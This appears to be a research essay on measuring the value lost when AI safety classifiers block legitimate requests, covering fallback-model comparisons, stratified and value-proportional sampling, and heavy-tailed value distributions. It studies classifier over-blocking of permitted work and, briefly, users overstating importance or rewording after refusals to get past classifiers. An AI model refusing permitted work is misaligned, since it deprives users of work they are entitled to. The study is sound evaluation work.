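The right weight for a flagged request is the value of the full model's answer minus the value of the user's best alternative. That alternative might be the fallback model, a reworded request, another company's model or doing the work by hand. Suppose a programmer would gain $1,000 from the full model and $950 from the fallback, while a toxicologist would gain $300 from the full model and nothing from any alternative. The programmer loses $50 when the classifier flags the request and the toxicologist loses $300, six times as much, even though the programmer's request is worth more.

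This difference equals d × v in the earlier formula, so a developer can measure it directly instead of estimating the loss fraction and the value of flagged requests separately. The developer could run a sample of flagged legitimate requests on both the full model, with the classifier off, and the fallback. Experts who don't know which model wrote which answer would then estimate how much work the worse answer would need to match the better one. This would measure how much better one answer is, which Anthropic's blind comparison of biology hypotheses did not. For agents, the developer would have to run each task to the end.

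Comparing two models is also more practical than comparing a model with no AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial of AI coding tools, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR believes this probably made the measured benefit too small.

Customers can do half of a paired run themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how a programmer can detect a block and send the request to Opus 4.8. A laboratory could save the blocked requests and Opus 4.8's answers, then run the same requests on a Mythos model if the laboratory later gets trusted access. The results would not represent laboratories that never get access, which may have fewer alternatives.

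Some published results give a rough idea of the possible loss. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose about 47% of the successes, nearly twice the one-quarter loss estimated from Agents' Last Exam. But these were general freelance projects, not requests that a classifier had flagged. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly because Fable 5 costs more per token.

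Experts' time is expensive, so developers will want to use an AI model to judge the answers. The Center for AI Safety tried this and found that its automated judge ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated their success rates. The automated judge accepted 18.8% of projects from Opus 4.8 and 17.9% from GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 8.3% and 6.3%. A judge that accepts too much poor work can make almost any fallback look adequate. If GPT-5.5 were the fallback for Opus 4.8, the human judgements would imply a loss of 25% of the successes, but the automated ones would imply a loss of only 5%.

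Any estimate also becomes outdated when the alternatives change, as when Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable 5's biology fallback. A better fallback reduces the loss even if the classifier flags the same requests, so developers would need to repeat the paired runs with each release.

### Gaming

If users learn that a classifier is more lenient with important work, they will describe their work as important. Suppose 1% of requests come from exceptionally valuable projects, and all of them say so. If only 5% of other requests make the same claim, about one claim in six is true. If attackers make the claim more often than other users do, it could become evidence that a request is dangerous.

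Weighting queries by spending would not solve the problem, because a wealthy attacker can outspend a university laboratory. Facts that a developer can check, such as an employer or a grant, are harder to fake. Anthropic is adding what it calls "account trust signals" to its classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. These may help it judge who is likely to do harm, but they don't measure what a query is worth, because a trustworthy user can still ask a trivial question.

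Gaming is less of a problem if the developer uses the weights only to evaluate the classifier afterwards, because exaggerating a query's value then doesn't help a user get it approved. Laboratories might still overstate their losses in a survey in the hope of looser rules, which is another reason to prefer paired runs.

### Privacy

A person or an automated system has to read flagged requests to estimate their value. These requests can include unpublished drug targets or details of unfixed software flaws, which customers may not want a developer's staff to see, let alone outside experts.

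Anthropic protected users' privacy in its productivity study by having Claude analyse the conversations and reporting only combined results. For the test with reworded questions, it used 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. Relying on consent would be riskier in a study of flagged requests. A drug company with a promising molecule is less likely to agree than a student with homework, so the sample could miss the most valuable work. Combined results could also hide that work, because an average over thousands of conversations can't show that one of them led to a discovery.

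Outsiders could still do useful work without reading anyone's conversations. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use and received only aggregate data. Such a group could ask for the estimated time savings for flagged and unflagged requests in each field. A laboratory could also do its own paired runs and publish the size of the loss without revealing its queries.

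### Bias against newcomers and low-paid fields

Weights based on wages favour fields that pay well. In Anthropic's estimates, the average management task is worth $133 and the average food preparation task $8. The same bias arises within research. If a patent lawyer earns $120 an hour and a postdoctoral researcher $30, an answer that saves each of them two hours counts four times as much for the lawyer, regardless of what the researcher might have discovered. Anthropic does avoid a bias between countries by using average US wages for each occupation, which gives a chemist in Nairobi the same weight as one in Boston.

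Weighting queries by users' success rates puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In its March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users. PPC Land reports that the gap remained after Anthropic controlled for task type, model and country. A measure weighted this way would treat blocking a beginner as a smaller loss, even if the beginner was about to learn how to use the model well.

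The bias is worse if newcomers also trigger the classifier more often, which could happen if the classifier relies on account history. Suppose newcomers and established users each send half of all requests, and their requests are equally valuable. The classifier flags 2% of newcomers' requests and 0.5% of established users' requests, so it affects 1.25% of the value. If the developer mistakenly gives established users' requests twice the weight, it will estimate 1% instead. If the developer then changed the classifier to flag 2.2% of newcomers' requests and 0.3% of established users' requests, its estimate would fall to 0.93%, although the classifier would still affect 1.25% of the value.

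## Sampling methods for value-weighted error rates

A developer couldn't calculate the value-weighted loss from its logs alone, even if everyone agreed on the value of each request. The logs show which requests the classifier flagged, but someone still has to judge whether each one was legitimate and how much its user lost. An outside auditor may have less information and may need to replay requests to find out which ones the classifier flags. Nobody can review a million requests this way, so evaluators have to work from a sample. When a few requests hold much of the value, the method of choosing the sample matters more than its size.

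### Why a simple random sample fails

The earlier worked example has 990,000 requests worth $1 each, 9,900 worth $20 each and 100 worth $10,000 each. Suppose an auditor knows these values but not which requests the classifier flags, and wants to estimate the affected share of value, which is actually 18.8%.

In a simple random sample, every request has the same chance of selection. A sample of 10,000 contains one $10,000 request on average, and none about 37% of the time. The auditor multiplies the flagged value in the sample by 100, because the sample is a hundredth of the population. About two thirds of the time, the sample includes none of the 40 flagged research queries, and the estimate is around 0.5%. About 27% of the time it includes exactly one, and the estimate is around 46%. The method is unbiased because the estimates average 18.8% over many samples, but any one estimate is unlikely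 to be close to that. The standard error, which measures how much estimates vary from sample to sample, is 29 percentage points.

An auditor whose sample missed every flagged research query would probably not notice. The sample would contain only small losses, so the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The auditor would report with apparent confidence that the classifier affects less than 1% of the value.

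Rare events cause a similar sampling problem even when every item counts equally. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the example of a platform where 2% of visible posts break the rules. A sample of ten posts would probably give an estimate of either 0% or 10%.

### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the auditor samples each group of requests separately and then combines the results. Let N_g be the number of requests in group g, n_g the number reviewed, ȳ_g the average affected value per reviewed request, and V the total value of all requests. An unflagged request has an affected value of zero. Then

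estimated affected share of value = Σ N_g × ȳ_g / V

and, if s_g is the standard deviation of the affected value within group g, the variance of the estimate is

Σ N_g² × (1 − n_g/N_g) × s_g² / n_g, divided by V²

The factor in brackets is zero for a group the auditor reviews completely, since a complete review has no sampling error. To estimate the value-weighted loss instead, the auditor replaces the affected value with the value each user lost.

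Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of reviews among the groups to minimise this variance. Each group's share is proportional to N_g × s_g, so large groups and groups with widely varying outcomes get more reviews. The table shows the allocation for 1,000 reviews.

| Value of each request | Requests | Standard deviation of affected value | Neyman allocation | Feasible allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
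| $1 | 990,000 | $0.022 | 40 | 305 |
| $20 | 9,900 | $4.36 | 78 | 595 |
| $10,000 | 100 | $4,899 | 882 | 100 |

The formula gives about 880 reviews to a group of only 100 requests. The auditor therefore reviews all 100 and divides the other 900 reviews between the remaining groups by the same rule. The standard error falls to 0.1 percentage points, compared with 29 points for the random sample, which used ten times as many reviews.

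If the goal were instead to measure the affected share of requests, Neyman allocation would assign 909 reviews to the $1 requests, 89 to the $20 requests and 2 to the research queries. An estimate of the affected share of value from that sample would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

The auditor has to guess the standard deviations before starting, because they depend on the unknown flag rates. In this example, a bad guess does little harm, because most of the difference between the groups comes from the values, which the auditor already knows. If the auditor wrongly assumed the same flag rate in every group, the allocation would be 750, 150 and 100, and the standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.16 points.

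A developer with complete logs can do better still, because it knows which 1,030 requests the classifier flagged and could examine nearly all of them with 1,000 reviews. It would also need to sample unflagged requests if a flag sends later requests to a weaker model even when they aren't flagged themselves, or if the developer has to estimate the total value of legitimate requests.

### Sampling in proportion to value

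An auditor can also sample requests in proportion to their value, without forming groups. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 random draws, and each draw is 10,000 times as likely to select a $10,000 request as a $1 request. The percentage of draws that select flagged requests then estimates the affected share of value without further weighting. The standard error is 1.2 points. But about 457 of the draws would select one of the 100 research queries, so each of those would come up four or five times on average, and the auditor would learn nothing from the repeats.

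The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works for samples that include each request at most once. If π is the probability that a request enters the sample and y is its affected value,

estimated total affected value = Σ y / π, summed over the sample

A request with a one-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50 requests. The estimate is unbiased as long as the auditor knows every request's selection probability and none is zero. In a stratified sample, π is n_g/N_g and the formula reduces to the one given earlier.

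To sample 1,000 requests with probability proportional to value, the auditor would set each request's selection probability π to 1,000 × v / $2,188,000. For a $10,000 request this gives 4.6, but a probability can't exceed 1. The auditor therefore includes every request worth more than $2,188 and spreads the remaining 900 reviews over the rest in proportion to value. A $20 request then has a 1.5% chance of selection and a $1 request a 0.076% chance. The standard error is about 0.17 points, nearly as low as with Neyman allocation.

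Financial auditors use a version of this called monetary-unit sampling, in which they sample dollars instead of invoices. They might pick every 2,188th dollar in the accounts and check the invoice it belongs to, so they can't miss an invoice larger than $2,188. If the books show $500 for an invoice that should have been $400, each of its dollars is 20% overstated. The average of these percentages over the sampled dollars estimates the overstated share of the whole account.

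The loss fraction plays the same role in a classifier audit. For each sampled dollar of value, the auditor finds the request it belongs to and records the loss fraction if the classifier flagged the request, or zero otherwise. The average is the value-weighted loss, even if the loss fraction varies between requests, because higher-value requests are sampled more often.

According to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, part of a manual for audit software, the method works best when fewer than about 5% of items contain errors, overstatements are more likely than understatements, and no item has a value of zero. The method selects individual dollars, so it cannot select an item recorded at zero. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* explains that auditors usually test zero and negative balances separately.

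A classifier audit could miss valuable research for the same reason. Suppose the developer's method for valuing requests assigns $1 to a query worth $10,000. The query has only a 0.076% chance of selection, so the auditor will almost certainly miss it. If it is selected and the reviewer notices its true value, the Horvitz–Thompson formula counts it as $13.2 million, six times the recorded value of all million requests. The estimator is still unbiased, but nobody would believe an estimate that large. An auditor should therefore take an extra sample of requests whose recorded value is least reliable, such as those from new users or those blocked before the model wrote anything.

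Auditors can combine both methods. In an example from the statistics software company SAS, an auditor divides travel expense reports into three levels and selects 6, 10 and 4 reports from them, with probabilities proportional to the amount claimed.

Business surveys use the same principle by contacting every large company and only some of the small ones. Statisticians call the large companies a take-all group. Hidiroglou showed in 1986 how to choose the cutoff between a take-all group and a single sampled group. In 1988, Lavallée and Hidiroglou extended the method to several sampled groups, choosing boundaries that reach a target precision with the fewest interviews. Lowering the cutoff requires more interviews with large companies but leaves less variation among the rest. An AI developer could set the cutoff for research queries in the same way. However, if the distribution of value has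 a heavy enough tail, the variance that these methods minimise is infinite.

### Using model predictions to save reviews

People who evaluate AI models also need to limit how many human judgements they use. In 2010, Sawade and colleagues proposed active risk estimation, which samples test cases more often if they are likely to be more informative about a model's average error. *Active Testing* (2021) presents a related method for cases that are expensive to label. A sample full of suspected failures would overstate the failure rate, so both methods give less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected, much as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does.

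Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the compute that active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. They used one model to predict where another would make mistakes on text classification tasks, and found that the predicting model could be a tenth of the other's size. Active testing typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25–50% compared with random sampling, with a median of 32%. Since they measured squared error, which halves when the number of labels doubles, random sampling would have needed about 47% more labels to match the median result. The method did badly in one case because the dataset contained many wrong labels. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

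Predictions can also be used to correct an estimate after the reviews are in. An AI judge estimates the loss on every flagged request, and people review a sample. The average difference between their estimates and the judge's on that sample measures the judge's average error, and is added to the judge's average for all the requests. Suppose the judge's average estimate is 20% for all 495 flagged $20 requests. For the 50 that people also review, the judge's average is 18% and the reviewers' average is 26%. The corrected estimate is 20% + (26% − 18%), or 28%. This correction would help with automated judges like the one the Center for AI Safety tested, which accepted far too much poor work.

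*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies this correction separately within groups, since an automatic judge may be accurate on some kinds of question and not on others. On a set of document summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's ratings gave an estimate about as precise as 600 human ratings alone would have given. However, the mathematical guarantee behind the method's confidence intervals holds only for large samples.

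*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) used predictions both to choose which cases to label and to correct the estimate. On image classification and tabular data, its confidence intervals reached the intended reliability with substantially fewer labels than existing methods needed.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed by amounts that vary greatly between datasets. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how likely an image classifier was to label them correctly. Compared with random sampling, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels on one dataset and a fifth as many on another, but just as many on a third dataset.

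Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the benefits of grouping, correction and unequal allocation in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. For human preferences between AI answers, random sampling without groups had a squared error 7–62% higher than sampling from ten groups based on an AI judge's scores. After grouping, even the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1–5%. Grouping and correction mostly use the same information, so an evaluator who has done one gains little from the other.

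Unequal allocation was riskier. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to decide which groups needed more human reviews. This reduced the squared error by 49.5% for one question-answering system but increased it by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the judge rated one group of answers as good with very high confidence, but people accepted only 77% of them. The rule had reduced that group's reviews from 25 to 5 because of the judge's confidence. Fogliato and colleagues also found that Neyman allocation could do worse than simple random sampling when the predictions were poor.

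Both teams therefore recommend starting with proportional allocation, which gives each group reviews in proportion to its size. This works when all outcomes count equally, but in the worked example it would put 990 of 1,000 reviews on $1 requests. For a value-weighted loss, reviews should be proportional to each group's total value. This gives the earlier allocation of 750, 150 and 100, which doesn't require guessing flag rates and is only slightly less precise than the optimum.

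### Weighting by views in content moderation

Social media companies have published error rates weighted by views for years. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. The company therefore estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

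YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review Google commissioned from an MIT statistician, describes how it is estimated. YouTube divides views into five groups by an automatic risk score and samples thousands of views a day, so a video's chance of selection within its group is proportional to its views. People then judge the sampled videos. Each day, YouTube adjusts how many views it samples from each group, based on violation rates over the previous 90 days. For the first quarter of 2021, it estimated a rate of 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

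Barnett tested the design on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. The lowest-risk group had 80% of the views but got about half of the 4,000 reviews, while the highest-risk group had 1% of the views and got 6% of the reviews. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, which a simple random sample would have needed about 6,800 reviews to match. Splitting the four scored groups into eight reduced the standard error only to 0.052 percentage points, so a developer probably doesn't need many groups.

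Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Its formula for prevalence is

Σ views × violation / Σ views

where violation is 1 for content that breaks the rules and 0 otherwise. Replacing views with value and violations with flags gives the affected share of value. Pinterest selects content with probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label it, and corrects for the selection probabilities. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. One daily sample also provides estimates by country, type of page and age of content. A developer could similarly use one sample to estimate losses by subject and type of customer.

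Relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimates less precise. In a simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But multiplying views by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as multiplying by the score itself did, because the results then depended on a few items with very large weights.

Reviewers' mistakes can matter more than sampling error. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless views as violations, about half of the measured violations are mistakes. Dobi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the measured rate. They then divide the result by the difference between the share of real violations the labeller catches and the false positive rate. In the worked example, misjudging one research query changes the affected share of value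 by 0.46 points, more than four times the standard error of the best design, so having two people review every request in the take-all group would be sensible.

Views are easier to use as weights than value because a platform can count them exactly. But they measure only exposure, so a view of a mildly offensive video counts as much as a view of a terrorist recruitment video. Like the share of requests flagged, prevalence can also change when the rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the Violative View Rate in 2025.

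Platforms are less careful about weighting their mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. That could be more than 100 million pieces, and the figure gives a post with ten readers the same weight as one with ten million. Meta would find it hard to weight these removals by views, since a removed post stops getting them. AI developers have the same difficulty when they try to value blocked requests.

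### What request counts missed at Google

Counting requests can also give a misleading measure of an online service's reliability. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) examines Google's office applications, including Gmail and Google Drive. Google had measured Gmail's reliability by its success ratio, the percentage of requests that succeeded. In one case, the most active 1% of users generated 62% of all requests, so the ratio mostly reflected their experience and consistently differed from what typical users experienced.

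In another case, a customer with more than 100,000 users seemed to have much worse service than other customers. An outside application was trying to copy a few very large mailboxes and kept retrying when it failed. The failed requests lowered the success ratio for the whole customer, although only a handful of people were affected, and they could still read their email.

Hauer and colleagues replaced the success ratio with user-uptime. The time between a user's request and their next one counts as uptime if the first request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. Gaps longer than a cutoff (30 minutes for Gmail) count as neither. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) describes Pinterest's use of the same measure.

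User-uptime would correct for retries and very active users. A chemist who gets six refusals in 20 minutes before finding a wording that works adds 20 minutes of downtime, however many attempts it took. But a chemist who gives up after one refusal and doesn't come back for an hour adds no downtime. The measure also weights every minute equally, so it doesn't estimate the value lost.

### A reporting template

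A developer or auditor could report the results in two tables. The first gives the affected share in each group. The table below shows a typical result for the 1,000 reviews in the worked example, if reviewers estimate the loss on flagged research queries at 50% but think it could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Flagged | Affected share (95% interval) | Loss fraction |
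|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, $1 | 990,000 | 305 | 0 | 0% (0–1.2%) | 5% (assumed) |
| Professional, $20 | 9,900 | 595 | 30 | 5.0% (3.6–7.1%) | 5% |
| Research, $10,000 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% (all reviewed) | 50% (40–60%) |

The second table shows how the overall result depends on the weights. Its ranges combine the endpoints of the intervals in the first table, so they are wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

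| Weighting | Affected share | Loss | Range for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own valuations | 18.7% | 9.2% | 7.3–11.0% |
| No request worth more than $1,000 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.3–2.0% |
| Research worth ten times as much, to include spillovers | 35.8% | 17.9% | 14.3–21.5% |
| Every request equal | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.003–0.07% |

In the first three rows, most of the uncertainty within each range comes from the reviewers' judgement of the loss fraction, which a larger sample would not reduce. The choice of weights matters even more, since those three estimates differ by a factor of 11. The last row, the share of requests affected, is imprecise because the sample contains few everyday requests, so a developer should take that figure from its complete logs.

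The developer should publish separate figures for false positives and intended blocks. Each report should name the versions of the classifier, the rules and the fallback model, and state how the developer assigned values to requests. If any of these changes between reports, the developer could score the same sample under both the old and new versions to show how much of the difference in the figures comes from the change.

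## How heavy tails limit the estimates

The sampling methods work well in the worked example because no request is worth more than $10,000 and the auditor knows which requests are worth that much. The value of real research queries has no known maximum. If it follows a power law, larger samples tend to include ever larger values, and an estimate of the average can stay unreliable even with a great deal of data.

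### Why more data helps slowly

If values have a finite variance, the typical error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as much data. A power law has a finite variance only if its tail index α is above 2. When α is between 1 and 2, the true mean is still finite, but the typical error of the sample average shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−1/α), so halving it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as much data.

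| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error | Value held by the top one in 1,000 | Value held by the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 10% | 1% |
| 1.16 | about 150 times | 39% | 15% |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 53% | 28% |

The error of the average shrinks slowly because it depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include a huge case. In a sample of n requests, the largest value is typically around n^(1/α) times the smallest possible one. With α = 1.5 and 1,000 requests, the largest is around 100 times the minimum and adds 0.1 to an average of 3. With 8,000 requests, it is around 400 times the minimum and adds 0.05. The error of the average is about as large as this contribution.

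A sample of 1,000 requests contains on average just one from the most valuable thousandth, so with α = 1.16 most estimates are too low and a few are far too high, as with the simple random sample in the worked example. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) explains that even a large online service may not have enough data, because the outcomes of interest vary so much from one observation to the next.

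The bootstrap, a common way to get a margin of error, draws many new samples from the data already collected and measures how much their averages vary. It can't reveal a huge case that the original sample missed. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) cites a proof that the ordinary bootstrap fails when the variance is infinite, and warns that two proposed repairs can be quite unreliable.

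### Why a calm quarter can mislead

A developer might try to learn how concentrated value is by measuring the share held by the top queries in its own data. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) proves that this method underestimates the share on average. Taleb and Douady simulated a power law with α = 1.1, under which the top 1% of cases hold 66% of the total. In samples of 1,000, the top 1% held only 41% on average. That average rose to 58% in samples of a million and 61% in samples of 100 million.

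Overestimates and underestimates of the top group's share don't cancel out, so the average estimate is too low. An extremely large case adds to both the top group's total and the overall total, so it can't push the share above 100%, but a sample without such a case can give a share far below the true one. This bias is severe when the tail index α is close to 1 and weak when it is near 2. It should therefore matter little for citations, where Clauset and colleagues' fit gave an α of 2.16, but it could matter much more for the returns from inventions.

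The same bias can create false trends. If a developer's traffic grows, the measured top share tends to rise even if the distribution of value hasn't changed. Averaging 12 monthly top shares also tends to give a lower figure than pooling the year's data.

Suppose that breakthroughs account for half of the long-run value of research queries, and that one happens at random about once a year. About 78% of quarters, and 37% of years, would have none. An estimate of the classifier's harm from a quarter without a breakthrough would be a poor forecast, even if the logs were complete and the estimate was exactly right for that quarter. A developer relying on it might conclude that value is spread fairly evenly and that its classifier does little harm. Taleb and Douady compare this to an insurer's profits in a year with few claims, which don't show how much risk the insurer carries.

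### Capping and robust averages

The simplest remedy is to cap large values, for example by counting every request above the 99th percentile as if it were at that percentile. The variance is then finite and the estimate converges quickly, but to a different quantity, because the cap removes some of the value. Under a power law, this cap removes 1.5% of the total value when α = 3, 14% when α = 1.5, and 46% when α = 1.16.

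Capping is reasonable if the largest values are mistakes, such as a price with three extra zeros, or if the classifier treats valuable queries like any others. It is a bad way to find out whether a classifier blocks the few most valuable queries, because it discards most of their value.

Statisticians have developed other averages that are less sensitive to extreme values. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys several, including median-of-means. An auditor using this method splits the sample at random into k groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages, so one huge value can distort only one group's average.

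These methods are designed to make very large errors rare. If we know only that the standard deviation σ is finite, the ordinary average guarantees an error below about 32σ/√n with 99.9% confidence. The bound is about 15σ/√n for median-of-means and about 4σ/√n for an estimator proposed by Olivier Catoni in 2012. At 95% confidence, however, median-of-means has a weaker guarantee than the ordinary average, with a bound of about 10σ/√n compared with about 4.5σ/√n.

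In the worked example, the classifier affects 18.8% of the value, but median-of-means would give an estimate of zero. For 99.9% confidence, the auditor would split a random sample of 10,000 requests into 56 groups of about 179. Only 1,030 requests in a million are flagged, so about 83% of the groups would contain no flagged request, and the median of the group means would be zero. The method's error guarantee would still hold, because for this sample it allows an error of more than four times the total value.

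Catoni's estimator counts very large values at less than their full size. The ordinary average is the number y for which the differences between the data and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator applies a function to each difference before adding them up, and this function grows much more slowly for large differences. With the settings for 99.9% confidence, a flagged $10,000 query in the same sample would count as about $5,300. The average estimate over many samples would be about 10% instead of 18.8%.

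This estimator also needs the variance, or an upper limit on it, which an auditor is unlikely to know. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) notes that estimators of this type are visibly biased when the data are not symmetric, and request values are extremely asymmetric.

Statisticians have extended both methods to data with infinite variance. *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) does this for Catoni's method. The extensions make extreme errors rarer, but they don't remove the need for 150 times as much data when α is 1.16. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no method can guarantee that the error shrinks faster as data is added when the only assumption is a limit on how heavy the tail is.

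### Fitting the tail

A better estimate requires stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the tail index first and then calculating the top share from it, so that the share accounts for the value of cases larger than any in the sample.

Estimating α and calculating the top share from it works fairly well if the values follow an exact power law. With 100 queries and a true α of 1.16, the 95% range for the estimate of α is about 0.93 to 1.39. At the upper end, the top 1% of queries hold 27% of the value, and at the lower end the average is infinite. With 10,000 queries, the range for the top 1%'s share narrows to 49–57%. But Taleb and Douady point out that estimates improve extremely slowly with more data if the power law is only approximate, especially when α is close to 1.

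Taleb and Douady also show that using a single best estimate of α underestimates the top share. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. The top 1% then hold either 46% or 13% of the total, an average of 30%. Using the middle value, 1.5, gives only 22%. They therefore suggest averaging the top share over the plausible values of α, or using a value of α near the bottom of the range.

Tail fits can also show effects that aren't real. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how toxic a small language model's answers were, with and without random noise added to its inputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to lower the tail index from about 1.46 to 1.03, which would make extremely toxic answers much more common. The data passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 1.10 and 1.09.

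Even the heavy tail was an artefact. The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, which distorted the fit. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a limit, the tails were light. A developer who asks experts to rate queries from 1 to 5 could have a similar problem.

By Zhou's formula, two sets of requests would each need at least 1,300 cases in the tail to reliably distinguish a tail index of 1.16 from one of 1.5. If the tail is the top 5%, that means estimating the value of at least 26,000 requests per set. This is feasible with automatic estimates based on wages, but not with paired runs judged by experts.

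### What heavy tails do to experiments

A developer could change the classifier for some users and see what they achieve, instead of trying to measure value in general. Technology companies routinely run such A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version of a product. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied how a company should divide its users between tests when a few ideas may be worth far more than the rest.

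If the benefits of ideas have thin tails, a few large tests are best, because a small test can't detect small benefits and will rarely change anyone's mind. If the tails are heavy enough, many small tests are better, because most of the value comes from a few ideas whose effects are large enough for even a small test to detect. For a power law, the dividing line is a tail index of 3.

*A/B Testing*, a 2018 draft by Azevedo and colleagues, used about 1,505 tests from Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. It estimated a tail index between 1 and 2 and concluded that Bing should run more and smaller tests. According to Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), by the same team, mentions similar tails at Facebook and eBay.

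An AI developer could try many narrow changes to its biology rules, each on a small group of scientists. For example, it could allow structure prediction for one group and antivenom design for another. If a rule were blocking extremely valuable work, a small test might reveal it.

Azevedo and colleagues ignore what happens during the test, because showing a bad idea to a few Bing users for a week does little harm. Loosening a biology classifier for 1,000 people, by contrast, could do great harm if one of them is an attacker. Running the new rules on stored requests would avoid that danger, but it would show only which requests the classifier lets through, not what the scientists would have discovered.

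The results would also be harder to interpret than Bing's. With millions of users in each group, the error in a group's average closely follows a bell curve, but with small groups it may not. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used data on how many videos people had published on a popular online platform. When they compared a group of 100 users with one of 1,000, the standard statistical test had the wrong false positive rate. In a trial with 1,000 scientists, a single breakthrough in either group could decide the result.

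### Unrecognised value, bounds and scenarios

Stratified sampling avoids much of this problem by reviewing every request in the most valuable group, but someone has to recognise those requests in advance. Suppose that in the worked example the auditor recognises only 50 of the 100 research queries and records the others as $1 requests. The auditor reviews about 300 of the $1 requests, so the sample has only a 1.5% chance of including any of the unrecognised queries. The estimate will usually be about 12.5% instead of 18.8%. If the auditor recognises only ten, the estimate will usually be about 4%. In both cases the auditor would again report a small margin of error.

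The most valuable research queries are likely to be hard to recognise, since even a scientist's full publication record is a weak guide to which paper will matter most. A range that does not depend on recognising individual queries may therefore be more useful than a single estimate. In the worked example, flag rates run from 0.05% for everyday requests to 40% for research queries. If flags are unrelated to value within each group, the affected share of value must lie between those two rates, however heavy the tail is.

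Scenarios can narrow this range. With the earlier loss fractions of 50% for research queries and 5% for other requests, the value-weighted loss is about 2% if research queries hold 10% of all value, 9% if they hold 46% (as in the worked example), and 18% if they hold 90%.

The range does not hold if the classifier flags the most valuable research more often than other research. If a few queries on one dangerous virus carry most of the value and the classifier flags them all, the loss could be far above 18%. The developer would then need a separate group for that subject.

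### The tail of catastrophic harm

Even a perfect estimate of the lost value would not be enough to choose a threshold with Elkan's rule, which also requires an estimate of the harm from answering a malicious request. That harm may have an even heavier tail. No one has data on epidemics caused with the help of AI, so the closest evidence comes from past epidemics.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths. The paper estimated a tail index of about 0.6, which would make the theoretical average infinite.

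The average can't be infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the tail and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the data. The estimate is higher because it allows for epidemics larger than any so far. The tail index stayed below 1 when Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% or left out up to seven epidemics.

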